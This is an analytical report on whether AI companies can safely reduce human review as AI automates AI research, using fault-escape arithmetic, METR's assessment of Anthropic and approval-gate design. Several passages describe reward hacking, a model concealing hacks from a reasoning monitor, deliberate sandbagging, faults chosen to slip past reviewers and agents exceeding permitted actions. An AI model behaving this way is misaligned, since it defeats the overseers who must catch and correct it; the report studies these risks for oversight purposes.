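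The overlap could be worse when the author and the reviewer are copies of the same model. Anthropic says that in its test Claude caught mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code, so Claude was mostly reviewing human work, but it now writes most of the company's code. If an agent cuts the filter short because it assumes the first page is representative of the whole document, another copy may well accept the same assumption. The one-third figure could therefore be too optimistic for AI-written code, although nobody has published the comparison.

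A reviewer built on another company's model might have different weaknesses, but the benefit may be limited because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

The formula also assumes that faults are accidents. A model that introduced faults deliberately could choose the kinds that reviewers tend to miss, and the average miss rate would then be a poor estimate of how many get through. In the example, 27 of every 100 accidental faults get past both reviewers, but a model that could predict which kinds get past could produce only those. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report considers a related danger called "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. The company judged that its precautions would probably prevent this from leading to catastrophe.

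Lermen objects that automated oversight needs a reliable overseer with the right aims, and AI safety research has not yet solved the problem of building one. This is a serious objection to relying on software alone, but a weaker one to using software as an additional check. An unreliable reviewer can still catch some faults, which helps as long as people don't check less carefully because it is there.

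### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Two faults that escape review can do very different amounts of damage if someone spots one within an hour and the other lasts a year. A better measure than the number of faults is

total harm = escaped faults × harm per day × days until someone fixes them

Suppose a company with both kinds of review lets 27 faults through and takes 30 days to fix each one, for a total of about 800 days of faulty operation. If it drops human review, 40 faults get through. If it also invests in monitoring and fixes each fault in 10 days, the total falls to 400 days, so by this measure the company is better off. But if its output were eight times as large, the total would be 3,200 days with the same monitoring.

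One of the best-documented failures of this kind happened in 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, and involved ordinary software rather than AI. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes it in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and forgot the eighth. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares it bought or sold to determine when to stop. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the old function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

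On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC observed that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the installation. The SEC concluded that a double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. This is good evidence for an approval gate, which would have taken little work because the checker only had to compare eight servers.

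The Knight case gives much less reason to rely on people who watch a process and step in when something goes wrong. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up soon after trading began, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and lagged when volumes were high. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail in the same way as the eighth.

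An automatic stop would probably have worked better than any of this. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. The company ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that rate, a stop tied to the limit would have taken effect within about a second.

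Knight noticed its error quickly because it was visibly losing money. The faulty data filter would give no such warning. Detection times also varied in 2026, when AI agents under test went beyond what they were allowed to do in several incidents. A human reviewer stopped the case reported by the UK AI Security Institute. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a January case only in August, after an automated search had missed some of the records.

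Anthropic then ran a much wider search. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and the search found no other cases as severe. No team of people could have read that many, so a search that relied on human reviewers would have been much smaller. But the first search had failed because it left out some of the relevant transcripts, and a better reviewer wouldn't have fixed that.

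### How a fault gets into the next model

A fault in the code or data used to train an AI model can still affect the model after the fault is fixed, because the model has already learned from it. Most other software faults are confined to the faulty code. If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, for example, fixing the code corrects the next payslip.

After fixing the data filter, the developer would still have to either retrain the model, which may be very expensive, or keep using it and try to adjust for its inflated scores.

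A fault in grading can be worse because it changes how the model behaves. If the tests for a programming task accept a program that prints the expected answers without calculating them, training will make that trick more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the reward without doing what the reward was for. The model may then use similar tricks on other tasks, even ones with sound tests.

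AI developers now use their models to build the next ones, so a model's bad habit can spread to its successor in several ways. The model may write training examples for its successor, judge which of the successor's answers deserve a reward, or write or review the training code. Fixing the original test later does not automatically stop the habit from spreading in these ways.

A grading fault matters more once people have left the process, because it can make the model worse at both writing code and reviewing it. Suppose it makes the next model a fifth worse at each. The model's fault rate rises from 1 to 1.2 per cent, and its miss rate from 40 to 48 per cent. Out of 10,000 changes, about 58 faults now escape instead of 40, an increase of 44 per cent, because the escaped-fault formula multiplies the two rates. If people reviewed the code and also missed 40 per cent of faults, their miss rate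 wouldn't automatically rise when the model got worse, and only 48 faults would escape.

A human reviewer can be useful even if she is no better than the software, because she didn't learn from the same training run. This depends on her forming her own view of the code. If she mostly accepts what the model tells her, she will tend to repeat its mistakes.

A developer who discovers an inherited fault can currently go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one, or pause. Lermen argues that these options might disappear if a future faulty system were far more capable than people and resisted correction. Even today, going back to an earlier model only helps if the developer knows when the fault first appeared, and several generations may have passed before the developer finds it.

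### When the indicator improves and the behaviour doesn't

Google has reported a small example of a training fault that would have looked like progress. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

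*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, while terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone tracking only those terms would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

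These figures fit into the formula. Imagine an automated monitor that catches a hack whenever the reasoning mentions it, so that its miss rate is the share of silent hacks. If the model attempted 100 hacks at the start, the monitor would miss about 11. By the end the model would attempt roughly 126, and the monitor would miss 46. The number of escaped hacks would be about four times as high, even though the words the monitor looked for had become much rarer. (This is a rough calculation, since it treats the 26 per cent rise in suspicious features as a rise in hacks.)

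In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, Google found that the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. So it is fairly likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the affected run. But that run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in a model that people use. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

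A human in the loop might not have prevented this. An engineer who read the training code closely might have noticed that the penalty applied to the wrong text. But one who approved the run because the count of suspicious words was falling would have made things worse, because her approval would have given a misleading number more credibility. Comparing the model's reasoning with its actual solutions exposed the problem. Software can make that comparison too, if someone thinks to ask for it.

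Reports of falling fault rates raise a similar difficulty. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that's right, there are fewer faults to catch, which is the most direct way to make human review less necessary. Whether it is right depends on how well the test detects cheating that the model doesn't mention.

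### Where less human checking has worked

In some fields, reducing human checks has been harmless or even beneficial. One of the best examples is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results.

Two radiologists normally read every scan, and half the women in the trial had their scans read this way. For the other half, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read each low-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan, helped by the system's marks on suspicious areas. In interim results, this cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. If every scan would otherwise have had two readings, the average fell to 1.12, so about one scan in eight got a second reader.

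Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not produce more false alarms. The miss rate fell by about a quarter, from 26.2 to 19.5 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that screening with AI was at least as safe as screening without it, and somewhat weaker evidence that it was safer.

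A radiologist still read every scan, and the AI system selected which ones were worth a second reading. That is a much smaller role than replacing both doctors, so the result is not evidence for removing people altogether.

Cancer screening is unusually well suited to removing a human check. The question is the same for every scan, and researchers can calculate a miss rate because a missed cancer usually produces symptoms eventually. A hospital can also try the automated system on half its patients and compare the results before adopting it. A company that automates the review of its training code has none of these advantages unless it creates them, for instance by planting known faults in the code.

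A computer-checked proof can show that a program works as specified on every possible input up to some size, while ordinary testing looks for failures on only some inputs. The programmer, or an AI system, states exactly what the program should do and then writes a chain of logical steps showing that it does so. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to read the proof.

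Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. The checker is also small enough for experts to verify separately, so a user can trust the result without trusting the model that wrote it. With an automated reviewer, someone still has to decide how much to trust its assessment.

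Until recently, proofs like these were too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. By comparison, experts took 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

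According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally without crashing or misusing memory. The guarantees apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to programs running in a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip and operating system. They don't cover other programs that use the same libraries differently.

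A proof brings the miss rate close to zero for violations of the stated property, but it doesn't catch faults that the property doesn't cover. The faulty data filter could easily pass a proof like these, because it reads the first page, finishes without crashing and never accesses memory it shouldn't.

Someone could write a better specification, such as "if any page of a document contains a test question, the filter removes the document". The agent's change would then fail, because no valid proof would exist. But the writer would need to know what the filter was for and define "contains a test question" precisely enough to include a question with one word changed. People would have to judge the specification instead of reviewing the code, and a mistake in the specification would affect every proof based on it. Anthropic's project needed relatively little of this judgement, because "doesn't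 crash" means much the same thing for every library.

Chan and colleagues mention an older example, the compiler, which translates code from more convenient languages into the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Programmers once wrote those instructions themselves. Now almost nobody checks the compiler's translation, and the software still mostly behaves as intended.

Compilers are a reasonable counterexample to the view that people must read everything a machine writes. But a programming language has exact rules that determine what the compiler should produce, and a popular compiler has many users who report its mistakes. A request to make a pipeline faster has no such rules and leaves out most of what the engineer wants, including that the pipeline's filter should keep working.

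Much of AI safety research is even further from these examples. Lermen points out that qualities such as honesty, or a willingness to accept correction, are hard to define and score. A proof checker can't help until someone has written down what to prove, and a trial like the Swedish one needs an outcome that researchers can observe. In ordinary engineering inside an AI company, a proof might well replace human review for a file-reading library, but someone would still need to judge which documents to remove from the training data.

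### What keeps the risk low for now

The limited capabilities of current models may help explain why such gaps in automated checks haven't led to catastrophe. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

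In terms of the formulas above, the reviewers thought each escaped fault would do limited harm, but they did not conclude that few faults would escape. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

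The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They had less access than METR's evaluators got later in the year, so their doubts about the monitoring could partly reflect what they couldn't see.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), a second review based on much more access, also concluded that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

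It is uncomfortable to depend on models having limited capability, because AI companies are working to make them more capable. A better model may make fewer accidental mistakes, but it can also do more damage with those that remain and could become better at hiding deliberate ones. Nobody can say with much confidence which effect will be larger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the models' behaviour or just taught them to do well on the tests.

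## How do faster research and fewer people change the risk?

Faster research gives people less time to find a problem in one AI model before a company uses that model to build the next. When fewer people are involved, fewer understand the work or could refuse to take part in something dangerous. Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, but nobody knows whether the pace will keep rising.

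### The feedback loop

A better AI system can do more research, and that research produces a better system. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. In a simple model, each doubling of capability takes *k* times as long as the last:

time for doubling *n* = time for the first doubling × *k*^(*n* − 1)

"Capability" can mean effective computing power here, which is how much computing an equally good model would have needed with the old methods. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and the company reviews its risks every three months. The table shows how long later doublings take, with the approximate number of reviews in brackets:

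| Doubling | *k* = 0.7 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months (4) | 12 months (4) | 12 months (4) |
| Third | 5.9 months (2) | 12 months (4) | 17.3 months (6) |
| Fifth | 2.9 months (1) | 12 months (4) | 24.9 months (8) |

If *k* is 0.7, the reviewers get four chances to intervene during the first doubling and only one during the fifth. Anthropic writes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so the fifth and sixth doublings could both happen between two reports six months apart. A fault that takes six months to discover would last for half of the first doubling, but by the fifth it could affect several new models in that time.

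The company could instead review every new model, but as models arrived faster, the reviewers would have less and less time for each.

If *k* is 1, AI improves at a steady exponential rate and the reviewers always get four chances per doubling. If *k* is above 1, progress slows and they get more. These cases are not necessarily safe, since the reviewers might waste their chances, but the schedule doesn't become obsolete.

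Small differences in *k* greatly change the forecast. At 0.7, the doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, so the model predicts unlimited progress within that time. At 0.9, the limit is ten years. Unlimited progress is impossible, so *k* would have to rise eventually, but AI could become far more capable than people before it did.

### What could slow the loop down

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. A weak effect at any stage raises *k*.

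Computing power could limit the second stage. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a company with ten times as much labour and no more computing power may just have a longer queue of experiments. Davidson adds that some improvements may only work, or only be discovered, in very large training runs. A training run that takes a month also delays whoever needs the result, however fast they think. AI can make the code more efficient, but as other steps get faster, any delay it can't shorten will take up a growing share of the cycle, as Amdahl's law implies.

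Diminishing returns could weaken the third stage. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that ordinary research needs more and more human effort as the remaining problems get harder. Self-improving systems have shown promise in coding, but it's unclear how well they can make frontier AI research more efficient.

The loop may also improve some abilities faster than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that models can improve by training on their own work when someone can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but less well elsewhere. Systems that grade themselves also learn to exploit their own grading. A company could therefore improve quickly at speeding up training code but much more slowly at deciding what the code should do, which is the kind of judgement the faulty data filter needed.

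Human approval also slows the research loop, so companies have a reason to remove it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its investor prospectus that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is central to its business and that it will lose to its rivals without it. In the same prospectus, Anthropic rejects letting Claude develop frontier models alone without effective human oversight. Anthropic can close the loop and keep effective oversight only if that oversight is fast enough for the company to stay competitive.

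### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the actual pace of research is METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's evidence included test results for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and interviews with roughly 15 employees.

METR roughly estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

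The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

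People are still involved in this faster research. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

### Reasons for doubt

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are running out of questions to improve on. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

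Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged, could also explain the public models. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

Readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic's redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because the company didn't want to help competitors. Even full access would not settle everything, because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

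The result is still more convincing than a company's claim about itself, because the assessors were not trying to confirm something they already believed. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A doubled pace is not enough to determine *k*, however, because METR's headline figure is consistent with both a one-time jump in pace and a continuing acceleration. Suppose a year of progress at the old rate counts as one doubling, so that Anthropic completed two doublings in the past year. If the pace jumped once and then stayed constant, each doubling now takes six months and *k* is back to 1. If each doubling was shorter than the last by the same proportion, *k* is about 0.62 (the solution to *k* + *k*² = 1), and the next doubling will take less than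 three months.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious. He thinks METR's findings count against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but that computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He concludes that "it could still go either way". METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but this is hard to assess from outside because Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

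### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's earlier example, a year at double pace brings an 81-fold gain instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still contributes its usual threefold gain, methods have to contribute 27-fold. That is three normal years of threefold gains, so research on methods has to go three times as fast.

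Cotra then allows for the computing power that experiments need. She uses a standard economic formula and assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally:

speed of research ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the speed of research takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates about four to nine times at the start of a speed-up, but raises this to roughly ten, with a lot of uncertainty, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

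The answer depends heavily on using a square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed would need only about 4.3 times as much labour. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which fits her estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people thought AI tools made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. It also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

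Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

If Cotra is roughly right, a manager who takes two days to answer a request for approval may now be holding up what used to be 20 days of work. That gives researchers a much better excuse for not asking.

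### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's policy treats it as a warning sign if AI doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

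METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR is right about the wording, because no existing measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when reasonable analyses of the same index give values from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold this imprecise works as a warning only if the company acts when estimates get close to it.

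Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about when the models crossed the threshold. If the July models were already past it, staff worked with them for nearly four months before the company announced it. At twice the old pace, that is almost eight months of progress. Crossing the threshold would not have forced Anthropic to stop, but the public could have asked about its plans sooner if the company had announced it earlier.

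### Slowing down on purpose

Anthropic has since said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月* (2026).

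A fixed wait has little effect at first and a large one later. Suppose each doubling needs one new model, *k* is 0.7 and no other progress happens during the wait:

| Doubling | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12.5 months | 15 months |
| Fifth | 2.9 months | 3.3 months | 5.8 months |
| Tenth | 15 days | 29 days | 105 days |

Even if research took no time at all, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four new models a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The table exaggerates the effect, because older models can keep doing research during the wait.

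Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that neither wait is long enough and that Amodei's proposals could still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. How the wait ends also matters. If the model is put to use automatically after 14 days, people are on the loop, with a limited time to object. An approval gate would prevent its use until somebody had examined and approved it.

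Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time.

### Fewer people who know how things work

People's share of AI research can shrink even if no one loses their job. At Anthropic, AI agents already work far more hours than employees do. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could also encourage companies to employ fewer researchers, leaving less human labour for oversight. They add that automated research may become harder to understand, for instance if it relies on new mathematics.

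Knowledge that only a few people have is easy to lose. Suppose three of a team's 50 engineers know why the data filter reads to the end of each document, and the company cuts the team to ten. If it chose whom to keep at random, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that none of the three remained. A sensible company would choose more carefully and write the reason down, but only if it knew that the reason mattered.

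Staff also act as a check on their employers, because they can refuse an order, resign or report wrongdoing. If each of *n* people who know about a dangerous decision has a probability *q* of objecting, and they decide independently, then

chance that somebody objects = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 5 per cent, the chance is 92 per cent for a group of 50 and 23 per cent for a group of five. Real people don't decide independently. They share a workplace and often a financial interest in the company, and each may leave it to someone else to speak up. So 92 per cent is probably too high, but a larger group still offers more chances for an objection.

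AI agents might object too, but whoever controls the model may be able to train it not to. Thousands of copies of the same model are also likely to respond in much the same way, so they can't replace a group of people with different views.

The public also depends on these people for information. Much of what outsiders know about AI-written code going unread comes from employees' remarks, and a company with few researchers would have few people who could share such information.

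### Decisions in fewer hands

Chan and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Davidson and others, warn that automation could concentrate control over AI development and weaken society's oversight of it. Today, a chief executive who wants to build something dangerous needs many skilled people to cooperate. If AI agents can do their work, a handful of people could decide to develop and use a dangerous capability with few checks inside or outside the company.

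Formal governance may not make up for this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to provide independent oversight. Founders control many technology companies, but they usually still need their engineers, which gives the engineers some power over decisions even without a vote.

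When a small group makes the decisions, fewer people can stop its members if they are wrong or want power for themselves. The group's decisions would not necessarily be worse, since five careful people could easily make better ones than a thousand in a hurry.

### What could become safer

A smaller staff also has fewer people who might steal or sabotage a model. The formula for objections applies here too. If each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a harmful insider, a company with 1,000 employees has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one, compared with about 10 per cent for a company with 100. Replacing the other 900 employees with agents removes the risk they posed but adds the risk that the model is untrustworthy, in which case every copy of it may be too.

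Agents are easier to monitor than people. Chan and colleagues point out that monitoring staff continuously is neither practical nor socially acceptable, while a company can log everything an agent does. Investigators could use the logs, rather than anyone's memory, to reconstruct how a faulty filter got into the code. The logs are less useful if nobody reads them or if a model's written reasoning leaves out what it is doing, as in Google's accidental experiment.

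The largest potential benefit is faster safety research. In the April 2026 study, Claude agents beat two human researchers by a wide margin on a safety problem. If AI sped up safety work as much as everything else, a company could build more powerful models without falling behind on precautions. AI could also help in other ways, such as by forecasting how criminals might misuse a new capability.

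Chan and colleagues doubt that safety research will speed up as much as capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. An agent can tell whether its code runs faster, but a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a useless safety technique look successful. Suppose capabilities work goes twice as fast as before and safety work goes 1.5 times as fast. After a year, the company will have done two years' worth of capabilities work and a year and a half's worth of safety work, so safety will be six months behind.

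How companies divide their resources between capabilities and safety research could matter as much as how fast each goes. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic has since moved more than 100 technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the company splits its computing power.

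Courts, legislatures and regulators won't automatically speed up when AI research does. If research moved twice as fast, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after four years' worth of progress at the old rate. Chan and colleagues suggest that rapid progress might push governments to act sooner, but it might also lead to hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

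Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The interviews help explain why researchers disagree, but they can't show how common each opinion is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Seven came from a search for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight from conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who have written about an intelligence explosion probably take it more seriously than most, but the interviewers also asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which should have brought in some sceptics. The study came out before METR's assessment, which has changed some people's minds.

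In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, had barely changed their forecasts. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. The most bullish of them had previously given such AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

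The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. They took it to mean that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 per cent.

Extending recent progress in a straight line puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in 2027, while extending employees' reports of their own productivity puts it in mid-2028. The main model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic and would all be wrong if the company's progress turned out to be unusual or overstated.

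A forecast that changes this much in three months could easily change again. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They say their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. Davidson, who read the same assessment, is less convinced that progress will keep accelerating, but he expects AI research to become much faster once AI can do all of it, even if *k* never falls below 1.

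## When should a person have to approve, and what makes approval effective?

People disagree about whether human approval should be permanent, depend on the stakes, or end once AI systems have proved safe. They agree more about what makes approval effective, mainly that the approver understands the work and has time to examine it. But hardly anyone has tested the proposed improvements on people who oversee AI research.

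### Should a person always decide?

Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to follow the Beijing statement's rule that no AI system should improve itself without human approval and assistance. They would lift the requirement only if a developer produced a strong safety case, and they see no reason yet to accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to remove the human. That seems right for AI development, because a missing approval can let a fault into a whole line of models, which is worse than losing a few hours to an unnecessary one.

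Some people would keep humans in charge even if AI made better decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) quotes Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". A secular version of the argument is that people can vote out a government or appeal against a judge, and might lose that power if a machine governed them, however well it did so. This is a strong argument about laws, courts and public spending, but it has little bearing on the faulty data filter, since nobody's freedom depends on who merges it.

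If people have to approve every change, their attention runs out and they start approving by reflex. Supporters of required approval therefore usually limit it to "consequential" steps, and then they have to decide which steps those are.

### Matching approval to the stakes

Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as a scarce resource. Under what they call "bounded autonomy", a developer specifies beforehand what an agent may do alone, which saves the overseer's attention for decisions that need human judgement. The agent must stop for explicit verification before a consequential action. It may also offer several options, so the person has to choose among them instead of accepting or rejecting one.

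A simple test for whether a review is worth having is

chance of a fault × share of faults the reviewer catches × harm per fault > cost of the review

Suppose 1 per cent of changes are faulty, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the faults, and each half-hour review costs $50. Review pays for itself if the average fault would do more than about $8,300 of harm ($50 / 0.006). If an automated reviewer has already checked the code and the human reviewer catches only 13 more faults in 10,000 changes, as in the earlier example, the threshold rises to about $38,000. A fault in the colour of a button would do far less harm than either amount, but a fault in the data for a large training run could easily do more than both.

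But someone has to estimate the harm before reading the change, and the filter change looked like a harmless speed-up. An agent that missed the danger when writing the code will probably also miss it when estimating the harm.

A cruder rule would work better here. The company could require a person's approval for any change to code that selects training data, grades a model or controls permissions, however small the change looks. It could also require approval at the last point where mistakes are easy to undo. For example, nobody could start a large training run until an engineer had read every change to the data filters since the previous run. Seeing related changes together should also make them easier to judge, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing work in batches.

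### Stepping back once AI is safer

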